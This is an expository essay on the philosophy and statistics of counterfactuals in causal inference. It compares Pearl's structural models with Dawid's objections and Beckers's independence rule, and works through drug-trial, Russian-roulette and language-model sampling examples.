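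Pearl has not always been so definite. As Beckers points out, Pearl wrote in 2011 that a response type could stand either for the identity of a case, such as a person's name, or for the characteristics that matter to its outcome. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez replied in *Imagine a Can Opener* (2012) that these are very different things. If U is a name, keeping U fixed only means that we are still talking about the same patient, and we cannot learn from her name how she would have fared without the drug. If U is a set of characteristics, anyone who measured them could predict without error whether she would recover with the drug and whether she would without it. This strong claim about the world might be false.

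### Dawid's objection

In *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), Dawid rejected this claim as unwarranted metaphysics. He and Didelez later added that determinism of this kind is out of favour in science and philosophy, which makes it an odd foundation for a general theory of causality. Dawid's decision-theoretic framework does without counterfactuals, so he did not offer his own account of them to replace Pearl's. He argued that a question about the outcome that did not happen has no meaning when no real characteristics settle both outcomes.

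Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, give two further reasons for doubt. Even in a deterministic universe, they argue, it is hard to account for a doctor's free choice of whether to treat, or for events after the treatment. For example, a patient might catch an infection a week later, and nothing about her on the day she took the drug would reveal it. Pearl could add the infection to U, since Tian and Pearl's list already goes beyond the patient's own characteristics. But then it is less plausible that U is the same in both worlds, because a patient who felt worse without the drug might have stayed at home and avoided the infection.

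A thought experiment by Vickers, which Gelman published in *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021), separates chance from people's characteristics more cleanly. Everyone throws two coins, and anyone who gets at least one head is executed. Taking away one coin lowers the risk of death from 75% to 50%. Vickers argues that this intervention works even though there are no hidden types of people who would or would not respond to it.

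Gelman's first reaction was that we can always define what would have happened to each person. We can do this for the coins if we assume that the first coin would have landed the same way whether or not we removed the second, but nothing about the person guarantees that. Under this assumption, removing the second coin saves the 25% of people whose first coin lands tails and whose second lands heads.

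Pearl's view therefore requires more than a deterministic universe. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers distinguishes the assumption that some properties of the world fix a variable's value from the assumption that we can sort those properties into variables connected by a stable function. He thinks the second can fail even where the first holds, and gives two examples in his December 2025 paper.

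### Beckers's examples

Beckers calls a variable realistic if it stands for a property that we understand and know to exist, even if we can't observe it. He also requires every combination of values in a model to make sense. A model could not include both a patient's age and whether she is over 60, for instance, because nobody can be 30 and over 60.

His first example starts with a deterministic system described so finely that none of its states can be divided further. In a small version, U is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and Y = U. Suppose we describe the cause, U, only with a variable Z, which is 1 if U = 1 and 0 otherwise.

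1. If Z = 1, then Y = 1. If Z = 0, then Y is 2 or 3 with equal probability, so Z does not determine Y.
2. To get a deterministic model, we need another variable W, so that Y is a function of Z and W. W must have at least two values, because it has to decide between 2 and 3 when Z = 0.
3. Every combination of Z and W must make sense, so W must also be able to take either value when Z = 1.
4. The state U = 1 would then come in two versions, one for each value of W. But we assumed that no state could be divided further.

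So no realistic W can complete the model. Z is a real property that causes Y, and nothing in the underlying system is random, but the relationship between Z and Y is irreducibly probabilistic. We can still define response types for Y, but they don't correspond to anything in the system.

The second example has two effects. Let X be a whole number from 1 to 100, with all values equally likely, and let Y = X and A = X. We describe the cause only by whether X is at most 40. If we know that it is, the probability that Y is not 10 is 39/40. If we then learn that A = 10, this probability falls to 0. Y and A are therefore dependent even when we know the value of their only parent. Neither is a parent of the other, because setting one does not change the other, so the Markov condition fails.

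This contradicts Pearl's claim that adding the hidden variables to the graph always restores the Markov condition. Because A reveals Y exactly, a hidden variable W could restore the condition only by fully determining Y. W would need at least 60 values to do that when X is above 40, one for each number from 41 to 100. All 60 would also have to be possible when X is at most 40, where there are only 40 numbers, so at least one of those numbers would have to split into two states.

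### Testing the examples

Beckers admits that both arguments assume a most fine-grained description exists, and that someone could deny this. He doubts that anyone could argue persuasively that there is none, and he thinks it would be a mistake to base a whole theory of counterfactuals on such an unorthodox view. He notes that Pearl himself writes of a deterministic extreme in which "all variables are explicated in microscopic detail".

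But the examples need more than a most fine-grained description. If we move the cut in the second example from 40 to 50, W can be the position of X within its half, so that X = 10 and X = 60 both have W = 10. This W is a real property of X, it can take any of its 50 values in either half, and together with the cut it determines Y and A. The objection also disappears if X can be any number between 0 and 100, rather than only a whole number. With a cut at 40, W can then be the fraction of the way X is through its part of the range. The argument works only if the finest states are separate, like the faces of a die, and are divided into groups of unequal size.

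This helps Pearl somewhat, but it does not give him what he needs for counterfactuals. In the example with the cut at 50, suppose that X was 10. What would Y have been if X had been above 50? If we keep W = 10, the answer is 60. But if we had numbered the upper half from the top, W = 10 would give 91. Both versions of W are real properties of X, so we cannot choose between the answers by requiring the noise to be real. The question leaves open which number above 50 X would have been, and knowing everything about the actual X does not settle it.

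The usual response to examples like these is to choose finer variables. In a case from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a cue ball hits two balls that lie at 45° angles from two pockets. If we record only whether there was a collision, learning that the left ball went into its pocket changes the probability that the right one did, so the Markov condition fails. The condition holds if we instead record the cue ball's exact momentum.

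This advice clearly works for pool balls. Beckers objects that nobody has given a criterion for choosing variables beyond choosing those for which the condition holds. Many variables also have no finer version. Causes such as inflation, civil war and gratitude have real effects, but no one has decided which microscopic states count as gratitude. "Taking the drug" falls in between. We could specify the dose and the time of day, but a patient who wonders how she would have done with the drug usually hasn't. Pearl discussed such questions in 2017 and concluded that a precise answer has to rest on metaphysical assumptions.

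### Independent outcomes

Beckers agrees with Dawid about determinism and unrealistic variables, but he thinks counterfactuals require neither. He applies his proposal only to causally complete models, meaning models that include every cause except pure chance.

For the drug, he replaces U with two noise terms. Y₁ is the outcome with the drug and equals 1 with probability 0.7. Y₀ is the outcome without it and equals 1 with probability 0.4. The observed Y is Y₁ if the patient takes the drug and Y₀ if she does not. Crucially, Y₁ and Y₀ are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities to find the share of each response type:

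| Response type | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Always recovers | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Helped | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Hurt | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| Never recovers | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |

The probability that the recovered patient would not have recovered without the drug is 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6, which lies between the bounds of 3/7 and 6/7. We can also get 0.6 directly. Her recovery with the drug gives no information about Y₀, so her probability of not recovering without it is 60%, the same as any other patient's.

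Galhotra and Halpern reached the same result separately. They express Pearl's idea of autonomy as probabilistic independence. Between the mechanisms of different variables, this is the familiar assumption of independent noise. They also assume independence between the rows of a single variable's table. An ordinary Bayesian network doesn't need this second assumption because its queries never concern the outcomes of two rows together. They prove that every structural model that meets both conditions gives the same answer to every counterfactual question. If we can observe all the parents, we can then estimate probabilities of necessity from observational data.

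Beckers had earlier reached nearly the same answers without extra noise terms. In that approach, when we learn that a patient took the drug and recovered, we change the drug row of her table from 0.7 to 1 and leave the other row at 0.4. This step corrects a mistake in *Causality*, where Pearl says we can apply abduction, action and prediction directly to a causal Bayesian network by updating only the variables that have no parents. In the drug network, only X has no parents. If we ask how the patient would have done with the drug, which she did take, Pearl's procedure gives a 70% chance of recovery, although we know that she recovered.

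Beckers proves that his two versions agree on the probability of necessity and the other counterfactual probabilities that researchers commonly use, but they differ on more unusual questions. Suppose a patient did not take the drug and did not recover, and we want the probability that two statements are both true: she would have recovered with the drug, and she would not have recovered with the drug. The newer version gives 0, because both cannot happen in one imagined world. The earlier version gives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, because it assigns each statement its own probability and multiplies them. Beckers leaves open which reading is better. The 0.21 makes sense if each "would have" refers to a fresh run of the drug's effect, but it is strange as the probability that two contradictory statements are both true.

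### Why independence, and when it fails

Only one of a patient's two potential outcomes, Y₁ and Y₀, occurs. According to Beckers, if the model already includes every cause, a correlation between them would have no basis in reality. He admits that independence is also an artificial assumption, and says its purpose is to make the outcome that does not occur irrelevant.

Dawid had briefly made the same suggestion in his 2000 article, proposing that we could treat a case's outcomes in different worlds as independent given all its relevant characteristics. He returned to the idea with Monica Musio in 2022. Robins and Sander Greenland, who defended counterfactuals against Dawid in 2000, made the same assumption for outcomes that depend on chance. Agreement between the two sides is a good sign for the rule, although they agree on it only for complete models.

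Our drug model is incomplete. Suppose half the patients are severe cases. As before, 50% of severe cases recover with the drug and 20% without it, while 90% of mild cases recover with it and 60% without it. Of 100 patients who take the drug in a trial, 25 severe cases and 45 mild cases recover. Assume that, among patients with the same severity, recovery with the drug is independent of recovery without it. Then 80% of the 25 and 40% of the 45 would not have recovered without the drug, which makes 20 + 18 = 38 of the 70. The probability of necessity is 54% instead of 60%.

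The answer changes because severity affects a patient's chances both with and without the drug. Her recovery suggests that her case was mild, and mild cases do better without the drug too. Galhotra and Halpern state that their assumption fails if an unobserved factor affects the outcome under several settings of the parents. Adding other traits to the model would change the answer again, possibly moving it as far as 3/7 or 6/7. A trait that made patients do well with the drug and badly without it would raise it.

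The independence rule therefore gives a single number for any table, but the number is right only if the table leaves out no such trait. That assumption is hard to believe about patients but more plausible for systems that people have built and understand. Beckers mentions computer programs and manufacturing, as do Galhotra and Halpern.

### Russian roulette

Treating chance as a hidden characteristic can lead to a bad decision, even though the observed probabilities are the same. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2025) gives an example.

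Some researchers have tried to express the medical principle "first do no harm" by giving more weight to a death that a treatment causes than to a life it saves. Suppose that saving a life counts as +0.5 and causing a death as −1. You have to play Russian roulette, and the default is a six-chamber gun with one bullet. You may switch to a seven-chamber gun, also with one bullet. Switching would raise your chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so you should switch.

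Now assume that your outcome with each gun is already fixed but unknown, and that the two outcomes are independent:

| With six chambers | With seven chambers | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Live | 30/42 | 0 |
| Die | Die | 1/42 | 0 |
| Die | Live | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Live | Die | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the rule tells you to keep the more dangerous gun.

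We can avoid this result by valuing only survival, but then we also lose the principle of doing no harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the principle and treat the outcomes as random. They first work out the value of each gun, which is its probability of survival, and only then compare the two. The difference is 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42. This is a gain, so it counts half, and the value of switching is +1/84. (We would get the same number by assuming that the outcomes are fixed and that switching kills nobody who would otherwise have lived.)

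The distribution of outcomes is the same in both calculations, but they differ in whether survival is a fact about the player or the result of a spin. Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate the difference with an otherwise fatal snakebite. One antidote fails in the sixth of the population who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the seventh who have an unrelated condition. The arithmetic is the same as for the guns, but now switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. They think someone might reasonably object to this.

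A third case is harder to classify. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and it can choose to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. As with the snakebite, the outcome is a fixed fact about each customer, but here the fact is unrelated to anything that matters about them. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that it could make sense to treat the outcome as chance. If so, for the noise to count, it must be both real and the kind of fact we care about when we compare people.

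Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the example seems absurd only because of its setting. If 6/7 of arrestees would not be rearrested under cash bail, compared with 5/6 if released, a judge who refuses to impose bail for such a small gain does not seem irrational, because bail is costly. In *The Application Matters* (2026), Mikhaeil agrees that the roulette example does not represent real medical decisions. He takes it as a warning that using such weights can lead to nonsensical recommendations if we don't actually hold them. Gelman went further in a 2026 blog post about Koch et al.'s paper, writing that he did not see the appeal of basing utilities on counterfactuals at all.

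### Deciding for one patient

The same disagreement affects medical advice. Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized decision making*, point out that a trial estimates the average effect among people who resemble a patient, which may differ from the effect on the patient herself. They propose combining trials with observational data to learn more about individuals.

Suppose that in a trial 49% of patients recover with a drug and 21% recover without it, figures from an example that Dawid and Senn discuss. The trial results alone are consistent with the drug helping 28% to 49% of patients and hurting 0% to 21%. Suppose we also have records of similar patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In these invented records, half chose the drug, and 98% of them recovered. Of the half who declined it, 42% recovered.

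In the trial, 49% of patients recover when everyone takes the drug. The patients who chose the drug and recovered also make up 49% of everyone, so none of those who declined it would have recovered with it. In the same way, the patients who declined the drug and recovered make up 21% of everyone, so none of those who chose it would have recovered without it. The drug therefore helps 49% of patients and hurts 21%. Mueller and Pearl argue that data of this kind can distinguish people who can benefit from a treatment from people who cannot, which trials alone would not do.

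Dawid and Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". They reject fixed individual outcomes and argue that a doctor should use whatever is known about a patient to choose the treatment with the better chance of recovery, because this leads to the most recoveries. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid also calls Pearl's counterfactual analysis of whom to treat "utterly meaningless".

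Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) make the ethical objection more specific in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*. If the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will generally let more people die. In our example, suppose a doctor does not know what each patient would choose and considers harming one patient three times as bad as helping one is good. Treating 100 patients would score 49 − 3 × 21 = −14, so the doctor would withhold the drug from everyone, and 21 would recover instead of 49.

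In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether counterfactuals contributed anything. They point out that Mueller and Pearl used the observational data in the counterfactual analysis but not in the approach they criticised, which bases decisions on the results of possible experiments. In our example, a doctor could ask each patient whether she would choose the drug, and then compare the two groups. Among those who would choose it, recovery is 98% with the drug and 0% without it. Among the others, it is 0% with the drug and 42% without it. The doctor can let the patients decide, and 70% will recover.

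Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful when they use the same information. This is strong evidence that the benefit of Mueller and Pearl's proposal comes from the additional data, not the counterfactuals. The proof does not settle how much weight a doctor should give to harm. Our example also did not need fixed individual outcomes, because a patient with zero chance of recovery would not have recovered, whether or not chance plays a part in other cases.

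### Which noise to share

Pearl's method keeps all the noise the same in the actual and imagined worlds, while the independence rule keeps only the variables in the model and draws the rest again. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend deciding separately for each source of noise whether to keep it or draw it again.

In their example, a friend took aspirin for a headache before an exam, but the headache lasted long enough to spoil the exam. We want to know whether a larger dose would have ended it in time. In their model, the length of a headache depends on its severity, the dose and a noise term. We should certainly keep the severity the same, because we are asking about the same headache. Whether we should also keep the noise term the same depends on what it represents. If it represents her weight, age and health, we should keep it. If it represents small variations in how much of the drug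 each tablet contains, it would be odd to assume that a different tablet would have had the same variation.

The choice affects the answer. If we keep all the noise, a 10% larger dose would have made this headache about 9% shorter, however long it lasted, as in the earlier result for the whole population. Suppose the friend's headache was 20% longer than usual for her dose. That mostly suggests a severe headache, but a weak tablet may account for some of the extra length. If part of the noise comes from the tablets, a new tablet would probably have been stronger than the one she took, so the larger dose would typically have made the headache 11% to 12% shorter.

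Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that structural causal models are sufficient but not necessary for counterfactuals, and that the models' requirement to share all the noise is sometimes too strict. A defender of structural models could correctly reply that we can always add a separate noise term for the second tablet and get the same answer. But we would still have to decide that the tablets' noise should differ, and we cannot determine this from the data on headaches.

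The probability of necessity for the recovered patient depends on the same decision. It is 60% if we keep nothing about her except whether she took the drug, 54% if we keep her severity and treat the rest as chance, and 43% if we also keep a U that determines everything and assume that the drug hurts nobody. The trial provides no evidence about which of these is closest. A doctor would have some evidence if they knew how much of the variation in recovery comes from stable traits, perhaps because some patients have had the illness several times.

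Even when the noise is real and fully known, it may be wrong to hold it fixed in a counterfactual. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) considers language models, which write a text piece by piece, calculating a probability for each possible next piece and then drawing one at random. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic procedure that starts from a number called a seed. If the program takes its seed from the clock, a literal structural model would give one answer to "what would it have written if the prompt had been different?" and another if we add "and if it had been Wednesday instead of Tuesday". Beckers thinks that nobody who asks the question cares about the clock, so he treats the draws as truly random, as the designers intend. Every later piece of text depends on the whole prompt, so under his rule nothing carries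 over from the actual text, and running the program on the new prompt shows what it might have written. Other researchers have designed methods that share noise between the two runs, which favours texts close to the original. If a thousand outputs are equally likely whatever the prompt, such a method always returns the actual output, while Beckers's rule leaves all thousand equally likely. He accepts that favouring similar texts is useful for some purposes, such as comparing two programs with fewer runs, but he regards it as a choice made for the task and not as a fact about the program.
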